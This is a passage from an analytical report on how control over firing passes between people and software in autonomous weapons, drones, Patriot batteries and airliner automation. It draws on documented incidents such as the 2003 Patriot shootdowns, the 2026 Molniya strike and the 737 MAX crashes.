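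The report is therefore sound to the extent that Park, an engineer at the manufacturer, gave this account to a named journalist. No independent test of the original version or of the safeguards seems to be public. Park had some commercial reason to say both that his gun could work alone and that his customers were responsible. Still, a company gains little from inventing a feature its buyers disliked, and his account fits the way the gun works, since the gun already does everything except decide to fire.

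How easily someone could undo the change depends more on the manual input than on the password, which limits who can unlock the gun but not what it can do once unlocked. If pressing the button only sends a message to the computer that controls the gun, a programmer could have the computer generate that message itself, and the manufacturer could probably restore automatic fire with a software update. If the button closes an electrical circuit that the computer cannot close, as US Army engineers have described for the experimental ATLAS gun-aiming system, somebody would have to open and rewire each turret. It is unclear from Park's account which design the gun uses. The gun's history suggests the first, because engineers who add a safeguard to a finished automatic weapon have less reason to wire in such a circuit than engineers who reserve firing for a human from the start.

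The customers asked for a change away from automatic fire, whereas Enemark assumes that temptation will push people towards it. They were guarding places such as air bases, where the gun shooting a member of staff is a more likely disaster than an attack too fast for a guard to handle, and a customer at war might ask for the original version back.

### Harpy and Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Harpy and the Harop, loitering munitions that circle over an area and then dive into a target, destroying themselves. The two differ mainly in how they find the target. The Harpy compares the radar signals it detects with types stored before launch. Once mission planners have chosen the area and the kinds of radar, the Harpy performs both critical functions.

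The Harop carries a camera and a two-way radio link. An operator watches the video, picks a target and orders the attack. During the dive, the operator can still call off the attack and send the munition back to circling. This is manual mode, with a much longer opportunity to abort than a missile normally allows. According to some descriptions, however, the Harop can also home in on radar signals without an operator, as the Harpy does. If so, it has two control modes, and a unit chooses between them when it plans the mission.

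Occasionally, the target is evidence of which mode the weapon was in. In April 2016, during fighting between Azerbaijan and Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh, Armenian officials said that a Harop had hit a bus carrying volunteers and killed seven people. If they identified the weapon correctly, an operator probably chose the bus on a screen, because an ordinary bus emits no radar signals for the Harop to home in on. If the Harop had hit a radar station, nobody on the ground could have told whether a person or the seeker had selected it.

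### Makers who say that approval is a setting

Like DoDAAM, the Ukrainian company DevDroid describes human approval as something it can add or remove. DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that use AI to detect and track people. Its representative said in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that the guns have no automatic firing option because of concern about hitting friendly troops. "We can enable it," he said, but the company first wants more experience and more feedback from ground forces to learn when the feature would be safe.

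On this account, the gun may be human-only for the soldier at the front, but the company could still enable the feature. The company's reason for holding back is also temporary. By the same reasoning, good feedback from soldiers would support enabling the feature, and guns already in the field might then receive it.

In 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces fighting there in 2020 had used Kargu-2 drones, made by the Turkish company STM. The panel called the drones lethal autonomous weapons and wrote that they were programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator. STM's chief executive replied that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Yet STM had advertised the drone's machine-learning software as a way to use it against fixed or moving targets. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating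 by itself, and it published too little about its evidence for outsiders to judge whether its account or STM's was right.

Manufacturers' statements are most convincing when they go against the speaker's interest. A company that has just been criticized over a killer robot has good reason to insist that a human presses the button, and a start-up looking for buyers has some reason to boast about what its software could do. The admissions by DevDroid and Park are useful because each speaker was explaining why his company does not sell the more autonomous version. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined 24 loitering munitions in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), and one of their main concerns was growing uncertainty about how operators control particular targeting decisions.

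### Jamming gives militaries a reason to put selection on board

A small attack drone normally sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. A jammer near the target can drown out both signals, and buildings or hills can block them as the drone descends. Both armies in Ukraine therefore use "last mile" guidance. According to dev.ua, the pilot picks the target and an algorithm steers the drone if the signal fails.

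In 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, an article on a secret test of autonomous drones, Major Danylo Polozhukho of a Ukrainian unmanned systems regiment says that his unit's systems can lock on to a target, track it and fly themselves over the last metres. He says the unit does not use drones that select and attack targets without an operator. Other evidence suggests that this has been typical. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes progress in partial autonomy, with human oversight still critical in decisions to attack.

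In last-mile guidance, the pilot still selects the target but can no longer abort the attack once the signal is lost. If a child runs up to a targeted tank in the final seconds, the pilot will not see the child, and if the tracking software switches from the tank to a car parked beside it, nobody can correct the mistake.

Jamming is harder to deal with when it begins before the pilot has picked a target. A drone that then crashes or turns back has achieved nothing, so a commander who loses many drones this way has a reason to want one that can keep searching. Much of the necessary equipment may already be on board. A drone that can lock on to a tank has a camera and a processor that follows shapes in the image. To search for tanks by itself, it also needs software that recognises them and a rule that permits an attack when it finds one. It may need a better processor too, but the airframe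 and explosive can stay the same.

The number of drones adds to the pressure. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, Serhii Skoryk of Kvertus, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare company, says that a missile costs perhaps a million dollars, enough to buy 10,000 small drones. An army that can afford 10,000 drones may not have enough trained pilots to fly them.

The most thorough protection against jamming is to build a drone without a radio control link. As dev.ua points out, an enemy cannot jam or take over a link that does not exist. But that same link would carry the operator's approval or an order to stop, so removing it conflicts with reserving some functions for humans.

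### The claim about ten Ukrainian drones

At a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in June 2026, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters in an autonomous "Terminator mode" to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that "Everything it sees will be killed." The team concluded from later piloted drone flights over the area that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

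In two accounts of a reported drone attack in Ukraine, people chose the autonomous mode beforehand, and jamming did not force the drones into it. Gerald Mako writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that the drones cut their own communications link, then searched for targets and struck. Tom's Hardware says that the team purposely switched them to the autonomous mode.

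If the story is true, the software performed both critical functions. It is unclear who had the authority to order this. Ukraine's rules bar drones from choosing human targets by themselves at the final stage, and according to 24tv.ua, those rules are why the test remained a one-off. If the rules already applied in 2024, either somebody with authority made an exception, in which case the transfer of control was authorised, or the team broke the rules, in which case the transfer might count as silent even though ten people in a field could have watched it happen.

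The evidence is weak. The only named source, Kokhanovskyy, develops drones himself, and Kyiv has not confirmed his account. 24tv.ua notes that nobody has published footage of the attacks or any other proof that the drones worked alone. Even the deaths were inferred from later flights by piloted drones, in an area where artillery and ordinary drones were also killing people. Small Wars Journal reports that Kokhanovskyy thinks the rules should change, and he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step. He therefore has an interest in persuading the public that the technology works, although he took a risk by describing a test that his government's rules would forbid.

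Mako writes that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal weapons against people in combat. He overlooks the UN panel's report on Libya, which made a similar claim five years earlier, also on incomplete evidence. He is more persuasive that such claims are hard to check. A drone without a link produces no operator's log or video for investigators to examine, so one would expect roughly this lack of proof whether or not the story is true.

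### The strike at Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented recent case is a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. In an investigation published on 24 August, *The New York Times* drew on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage. According to The Insider's summary, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators directed the drone to that petrol station, and software trained to recognise propane tanks chose the target on the final stretch.

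The drone crashed before reaching a tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said this was the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

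Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the reasons for thinking that the drones worked alone. They carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Ukrainian officials said the module in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so experts could see terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

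The missing antennas and the radio silence suggest that no operator could watch or stop the attack. (A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable is also radio-silent and needs no antenna, but it has to carry a spool of cable, which investigators would hope to find.) This evidence does not show that software chose a target, because a drone without a radio might fly to a point that someone had marked in advance. The terrain images fit that explanation too. Propane tanks do not move, so a planner could have picked one from a photograph before launch.

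The code is the strongest evidence against this simpler explanation, because a drone flying to a marked point does not need a list of the kinds of object to attack. If the Ukrainian experts read the code correctly, the software could select targets by category. But the public has to trust their description, and the code may have been in the module without running on that flight. The drone hit a wall on the way, so no witness could have seen it reach an object it had selected.

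Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone also does not appear in the *New York Times* article. Officials instead showed the reporters the remains of two other drones, and the reporters photographed the modules inside. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, but this does not establish what software was on them.

Evidence from other drones makes the Ukrainian account more plausible. Bondar's CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), describes an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, that seemed to select targets independently and coordinated with others by visual markings, which could explain how a radio-silent group stays together. The study cites Ukrainian technical analysis that found no communication parts for operator control in intercepted V2Us. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's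 defence ministry, reported a similar Molniya with only a camera and a computer, according to Rambler's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота*. Much of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and that is a reason for caution. But Ukraine cannot easily present such weapons as uniquely Russian, because its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that it had tested its own target-selecting systems in occupied Crimea.

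The evidence makes it likely that nobody could intervene in the drone's final approach, and fairly likely that the software could pick its own target. It is reasonable to infer that the software did so on 6 July, but investigators have not shown this publicly.

Even on the Ukrainian account, the Molniya's operators did part of the selecting, because they chose one petrol station in a city and left the software to choose an object there. This puts the Molniya between a missile that locks on to a tank its crew has picked and a drone that may strike any tank in an area. The operators had already accepted most of the danger to people nearby when they chose the station. The three deaths seem to have resulted from a failure in flying, which Enemark counts as a non-critical function, rather than from a bad choice of target. A pilot with a video link might have steered over the building or called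 off the attack, so the lack of a link mattered even if the software's choice of target did not.

Defenders in Zaporizhzhia already act on the belief that software picks the targets. Tom's Hardware reports that they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If drones with these modules began to miss covered tanks and hit uncovered ones, that would be some evidence of how the drones select targets, and getting it would not require reading their code.

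### What an outside observer can establish

The table sets out the division of work in each system as far as public evidence allows.

| System | Who selects | Who fires | What changes this | Who can order the change | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Crew, or software following doctrine statements | Crew, or software in Auto-Special | The mode and the statements. The key can block firing in every mode | The captain | Good on design, thin on use at sea |
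| Phalanx | Crew and software, or software alone | Crew, or software in automatic mode | A control panel | Officers on the ship | Good, with one documented accident |
| SGR-A1 | Software detects, a person reportedly decides | A person, reportedly | Unclear | Unclear | Conflicting statements |
| Super aEgis II | Software finds the target, a person accepts it | A person, after a password | New software or new wiring | Probably the maker | One interview with the maker |
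| Harpy | Software | Software | Nothing in flight | Mission planners, before launch only | Fairly good |
| Harop | Operator, or perhaps a radar seeker | Operator, or perhaps software | The choice of mode for the mission | Mission planners | Fair, with doubt about the second mode |
| DevDroid guns | Software tracks, operator decides | Operator | The maker enabling a feature | The maker | One interview, reported by the BBC |
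| Ukrainian quadcopters, 2024 | Software, reportedly | Software, reportedly | A mode set for the mission | Unknown | One developer's word |
| Molniya, July 2026 | Operators chose the place, software reportedly chose the object | Software, reportedly | Equipment and code loaded before launch | Unknown | Wreckage and code, as Ukrainian officials describe them |

An outside observer can sometimes show that no person approved an attack, as when a drone has no communications link, but it is much harder to show that a person did. An antenna shows only that someone could have sent a command. The link may carry video to an operator who approves each target or to one who only watches, or it may have lost its signal several minutes before the strike.

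The Molniya illustrates the difficulty, because Russian forces fly the same airframe both with pilots and, it appears, without them. The pilotless version could be identified because it had no antenna. A more careful builder could keep the antenna and the pilot's controls and add software that searches for targets whenever the signal drops. That drone would look from the ground like one that needs a pilot, and would behave like one on most flights.

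Inspecting the drone before a mission would help only if the inspectors could read its software and make sure that nobody changed it afterwards. Mako observes that military institutions write rules for equipment, buy it and maintain it, but never planned for a software update that greatly expands its abilities a week later. Even a detailed photograph of a gun or a drone can therefore show only what parts it had that day, not whether it will wait for a person's decision the next time it finds a target.

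## Accidents in which operators misread who or what was in control

Accident investigators can sometimes learn what a crew believed when its weapon fired by questioning the crew and comparing their answers with recordings. The most useful weapon cases are two launches by American Patriot missile batteries in 2003, which killed three allied airmen. Civil aviation has fuller records because airliners carry flight recorders and investigators normally publish their findings.

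Much of the vocabulary for these accidents comes from research on airline pilots. In a 1995 article, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Nadine Sarter and David Woods explained why mode errors become more likely as automation grows. On a simple machine, only the user changes the mode, and the typical error is to do something that would have been right in another mode. In a modern cockpit, the mode can also change because the aircraft reaches a certain height, a protective function activates, or the other pilot presses something. Pilots can then make an error by failing to act, because nothing prompted them to check the mode. Sarter and Woods called the ability to keep track of the mode and its changes "mode awareness".

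### The Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a van from which a small crew controls them. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes: semi-automatic, which is an approval mode, and automatic, which is a veto mode.

John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft were unlikely to be at that altitude, and in a nuclear war the United States would have tolerated a great deal of risk. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners and allied jets, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence what the software did. When the Army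 first fielded the Patriot in the 1980s, it issued guidance telling crews not to use that mode.

Patriot crews set the guidance aside in the 1991 Gulf War, switching to automatic because Iraqi ballistic missiles flew too fast for people to handle one by one. Stories circulated of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no Patriot hit one, and the Army ended the war with great confidence in the system. Hawley warned about automatic operation in a 1992 paper, but he says his conversations with the people who developed the system and its training had no effect.

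### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, as the aircraft began its descent. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The Patriot crew then launched a missile in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

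The British board listed eight contributory factors. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought criteria based on the known Iraqi threat would have been much tighter. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the air traffic around them. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the two identification signals that might have saved the aircraft.

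The Tornado's crew were also mistaken about a machine, as they believed their identification equipment was working. They had checked its switches at the right times, but it had probably lost power without setting off a warning in the cockpit. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry asked for a warning covering every kind of failure and a test of each aircraft's identification signal after take-off.

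U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, gave more weight to the aircraft's failed equipment. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its officials blamed the misidentification on that failure and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures. The explanations are compatible, but they point to different remedies. A better transponder would have protected this Tornado, but only narrower criteria would have protected any aircraft whose transponder had failed.

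Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British board put it at about a minute, whereas Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different intervals, perhaps one starting when the track first appeared and the other when it met every criterion. The difference matters for design because a crew with a minute might have radioed the neighbouring battery to ask what it could see. The board also thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, had the crew waited.

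The British summary does not say which mode the battery was in. If the crew had to authorise the launch, as the summary's wording suggests, the accident was a case of human control being gradually hollowed out. In that case, reserving the launch decision for humans would not have prevented the accident, because a human did authorise the launch. Tighter criteria, a second source of information or a crew in the habit of questioning the display might have prevented it.

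Trust in the software suited the war badly, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. The Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", a design meant for heavy missile attacks. In thirty days of fighting, however, the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. If the software had misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile (an invented rate, for illustration), it would have shown about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screens would have been friendly aircraft, even though the software had classified 99.99% of flights correctly. An operator who learned in training that the system is almost never wrong would have had no reason to expect this.

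### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The software could still pick out targets but could not fire at them until someone returned a launcher to ready.

| Battery's mode | Launchers | What happens when the software reports a ballistic missile |
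|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | Nothing |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | The battery waits for an operator to authorise firing |
| Automatic | Standby | Nothing |
| Automatic | Ready | The battery fires unless an operator stops it |

While the launchers are on standby, the battery behaves the same in both modes, so an officer who has lost track of the mode cannot tell from its behaviour which one is active. The difference appears only when someone brings the launchers to ready, and by then a missile may already be launching.

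On 2 April, in Hawley's account, radar interference produced the false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in this mode or forgot under pressure. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the place where the missile should have been. It detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead and hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

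If this is right, it is the clearest known case of control passing to software as a side effect of another command. It is also a classic mode error in Sarter and Woods's sense, since the order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode. It also shows that making a function human-only protects people only if whoever performs the required act understands it as the decision to fire. Under the standby rule, no launcher could fire until a person gave an order, but a person gave that order when nobody had decided to attack anything.

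Central Command's account is different. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing the official summary, reports that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. On this account, people deliberately fired at a target they had misidentified, and nobody misread the mode.

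The two versions may be closer than they look. Hawley calls the order to bring launchers to ready "tantamount to an order to engage", so someone condensing a long investigation could have recorded it as an order to launch. This is a guess, and it does not explain why one version has a false track and the other a real aircraft. Hawley's own publications differ on this point. In 2007, he wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, whereas his 2017 account includes the radar interference.

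The unintended launch Hawley describes is probable but not proven, and it rests on the account of one well-placed expert. He and his colleagues spent much of 2004 reading the investigation documents and interviewing people who knew the system, and the specific mechanism he describes fits the Defense Science Board's remarks about a largely automatic protocol. However, he was not there, he published this account 14 years later, and it supports a warning he had given in 1992. The Defense Science Board also cautioned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

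Several design features would have interrupted the sequence that Hawley describes. A display at headquarters could have shown each battery's mode beside the status of its launchers. The software could have warned the crew that a launcher would fire as soon as it became ready, and prompted them to confirm. Or the system could have switched to semi-automatic mode whenever a launcher left standby, so that the crew always had to take a further step to fire. The last interlock would be the surest, but it would delay the response to a real ballistic missile by seconds.

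Operators can be blamed even when they did not know what the machine was about to do. According to Hawley, the director never meant to launch the missile, but an Army board recommended reprimanding him because he had not used the Patriot's ability to call off a missile in flight. Hawley considered this criticism hindsight. Central Command told the *Washington Post* that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the recommendation apparently came to nothing.

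### What the Army changed

The quickest changes were orders. Commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. Hawley adds that the Air Force, which had authority over the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. He doubts that this is practical against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask. No more missiles came, so the rule was not tested against them. These measures were control in use, so a later commander could lift them.

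Changing the system took longer. The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army rewrote the software. It also tried out a larger command post, modelled on the combat information centres of Aegis ships, because it no longer thought two people in a van should conduct engagements alone. In the 2006 operational test, which Hawley helped to evaluate, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. He blamed this partly on the crews' poor preparation, so the result is weak evidence about the new software itself. Ten years later, he was still reporting similar failures in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

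Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He also found that the American requirement for "positive human control" had made little difference to air defence, because officials could claim to meet it by keeping somebody at the console.

### What air defence leaves for people to do

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues the automated features of 28 air defence systems and then examines failures involving four of them. The cases are the Patriot shootdowns, an American cruiser's shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988, the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Iranian forces' shootdown of a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020.

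Bode and Watts's main finding is that the operator's job has shrunk and become harder. As militaries handed more tasks to machines, operators moved from controlling the weapon to supervising it, which left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator may do nothing for hours and then have seconds to judge whether a computer has made a mistake, using information that mostly comes from the same computer. Bode and Watts argue that human control has become meaningless in single decisions, because people have no time to weigh them. They argue that it has also become meaningless over the decades, as each newly automated task makes automating the next seem normal.

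Bode and Watts name three things an operator needs to exercise real control: an understanding of how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, an understanding of the situation, and the capacity to question the system's output. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18, the tactical director lacked the first, at least at the moment that mattered. Those who fired on the Tornado lacked all three to some degree. Bode and Watts also insist on control at the point of use and reject the idea that good decisions during development can make up for its absence. They disagree on this with Horowitz and Wood, who accept human judgment exercised before launch.

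The cases support the description of the operator's job better than the claim that automation caused the failures. Bode and Watts chose incidents in which a weapon hit the wrong aircraft, so they cannot show how often supervision works. The 1988 case is also partly evidence against blaming automation. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people, after members of its crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. The Pentagon's investigators found from the ship's recordings that its Aegis system had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing. More attention to the system's data might have saved the passengers. But the crew still had to find the right fact on a crowded display in a few minutes, during a gunfight with Iranian boats, which fits Bode and Watts's description of the operator's job well.

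### China Airlines Flight 140

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. He accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sets the automation to abandon the landing and climb. Engine power rose and the aircraft levelled off above its proper path. The captain told the first officer that he had triggered the lever and should disengage the mode. The crew failed to disengage it and then engaged the autopilot, which began the go-around.

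The first officer still wanted to land, so he pushed the control wheel forward, which moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, to bring the nose down. The autopilot responded by tilting the whole horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface that holds the elevators, to bring the nose up. The first officer and the autopilot worked against each other until the stabiliser had nearly reached its limit. When the captain took over, he could not hold the nose down. An automatic protection against stalling added engine power, which pushed the nose up further. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

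Control passed to the software as an unauthorised side effect of a hand movement. The display showed the go-around mode and the captain spoke of it aloud, so the transfer was not hidden. The pilots knew the mode's name but did not understand that pushing the wheel would make the autopilot trim harder in the opposite direction instead of overruling it. A mode display alone was therefore not enough to save them. The aircraft also did not alert them that the stabiliser was moving, because the sound that normally accompanied this movement was silent while the autopilot was engaged.

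After similar incidents with other operators, Airbus had already recommended a modification in 1993 that would disconnect the autopilot in this mode if a pilot pushed hard on the wheel. China Airlines had not judged it urgent and planned to install it when the flight control computers next needed repair. After the crash, the French authorities made it compulsory. Weapon software should likewise give way when a person physically resists what it is doing, and a designer should not expect someone under stress to find the correct menu first.

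### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that could counter this by moving the stabiliser to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and most pilots moved to the new aircraft from older 737s after a short course.

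On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 indicated that the nose was dangerously high, and MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, pushed it down. The captain used the switches on his control column to bring it back up, but after a few seconds MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column would have stopped any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing had designed MCAS to bypass that feature.

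This case is closest to the update route. Nobody had told the crew that MCAS existed, so they cannot be said to have confused one mode with another. They could see the trim wheel turning, but could not tell what was turning it or when it would start again.

After the crash, Boeing and the American regulator told pilots about the symptoms and reminded them of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which is to cut the power to its motor. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 met the same problem and cut the power, but at the speed they had reached, they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS brought the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Regulators let the aircraft return to service only after Boeing changed the software so that it compares two sensors, acts once rather than repeatedly, and never moves the stabiliser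 further than a pilot can counteract with the column.

The Ethiopian crash weakens the case for relying on disclosure. A weapon's crew might likewise read in a bulletin that an update lets the software fire after ten seconds of silence, and still be unable to stop it in time. Limiting what the new function can do would protect them whether or not they had read the bulletin.

### The accidents that nobody investigates

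These cases show that people can lose track of who or what is in control, and roughly how it happens, but not how often. Two of the eleven Patriot engagements by American units (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Two of about 41,000 coalition flights, or about one in 20,000, were hit this way. Neither figure measures how often officers were wrong about a battery's mode. Measuring that would require counting every such mistake, including the many made when no target appeared and nothing happened. There is also no comparable figure for batteries in semi-automatic mode, so the record cannot show how much safer requiring approval would have been.

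Near misses would help, because there are more of them, but they tend to go unreported even in aviation. The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, cut the power to the stabiliser and landed safely. Their written report left out the symptoms that would have helped the engineers most. In the military, a near miss may become public only because it accompanies a hit. In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea. One missile hit, forcing the crew to eject, and the other narrowly missed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the 152-page investigation, in which investigators blamed mistakes in the moment, rushed training and failed equipment.

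Secrecy further limits the public evidence. The full Defense Science Board report on the Patriot is classified, as are the reports of the Army's boards of inquiry, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18. In the cases that did become public, the victims were allied aircrew or airline passengers, whose governments and families could demand an explanation. If a silent transfer of control killed people on the enemy's side, there might be nobody able to insist on an inquiry.

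Some failures would go unnoticed. If the track on 2 April had been a real Iraqi missile, the director would have given the same order with the same false belief, the launcher would have fired although he did not intend it to, and the Army would have recorded a successful interception.

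## Experiments and surveys on handing over and taking back control

Experimenters can repeat the same situation hundreds of times, count harmless mistakes that don't appear in accident records, and change one feature of the machine while keeping the rest the same. But experiments are less realistic than actual operations, because most participants have been students or members of the public rather than trained crews, and their wrong answers don't kill anyone.

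### Who changes the mode, the operator or the software

Between 2008 and 2013, researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory ran experiments in which one person supervised several simulated drones. Participants assigned tasks to the drones, planned their routes and analysed images, but did not fire anything. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise the results. The researchers could set the level of automation separately for each task. At one level the software waited for the participant's consent, as in approval mode, and at a higher one it went ahead unless the participant objected, as in veto mode.

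One group of experiments tested adaptive automation, in which the system changes the division of work. The software tracked each participant's performance on five kinds of task and took over more of the image analysis when performance fell. Participants did better than with a fixed level of automation. They also preferred the adaptive version and felt it reduced their workload.

But the software raised the level of automation more often than it lowered it. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that the automation improved participants' scores at high levels, which made it harder to meet the criteria for handing work back. When the researchers relaxed those criteria, participants spent more time at lower levels. Similarly, a drone that moved to veto mode whenever its operator fell behind could end up spending most of the day in that mode. Whoever approved the rule would have authorised each switch in advance,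 but nobody would have decided on that overall result.

The benefit may not have come from matching the automation to the person. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, split 24 participants into two groups. The level of automation changed with performance in one group and with time in the other. The groups' performance did not differ significantly, although the level changed more often in the performance-based group. Perhaps any change in level makes people more alert. With so few participants, though, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

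The laboratory also had the same participants try both adaptive automation and adaptable automation, in which the person chooses the level of automation. When participants chose the level, they were slightly better at a separate task of noticing changes and slightly slower at analysing images. Ruff and Calhoun's explanation is that choosing the level keeps people alert but takes some of their time. The result is tentative because their report doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the differences.

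Personality seemed to affect which level of automation people chose. Highly extraverted participants tended to pick the level at which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted participants tended to pick the one that required their consent. If this also happened with weapons, and commanders left the choice to operators, two crews with the same orders and the same drone could use different levels because of temperament.

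People also have to recognise when they need help. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) points to research in which people were overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload, which is an argument for letting the system decide when they need it. The review *Teaming with Technology* finds that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance, but it warns about opaque or badly timed switching. It favours changes that the user can see and quickly override.

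These findings support adaptive automation for a drone's navigation better than for its weapons. Reducing workload is a good reason to let software take over route planning. But adaptive automation helps most when the operator is overloaded, and an overloaded operator is the least likely to notice that the software has started to fire by itself.

Few of these experiments directly measured whether participants knew which mode the system was in. The best evidence comes from trials in which participants first allocated tasks to drones and then rerouted the drones. They did better when both jobs had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the difference partly to mode errors, and warn that fine adjustments to automation meant to relieve an operator could cause enough confusion to cancel the benefit. However, they inferred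 the mode errors from performance and did not stop participants to ask which mode they thought each task was in.

Operators like being able to switch easily. Nineteen drone operators tried a prototype with several levels of control, from flying by hand to spoken commands that start a sequence of automated tasks. They rated it as promising, and Ruff and Calhoun praise its "seamless transition back and forth between control levels". Seamless switching is a sensible goal for flying, but for firing it is close to the feature that Enemark thinks makes human control less meaningful.

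### Taking over after the automation fails

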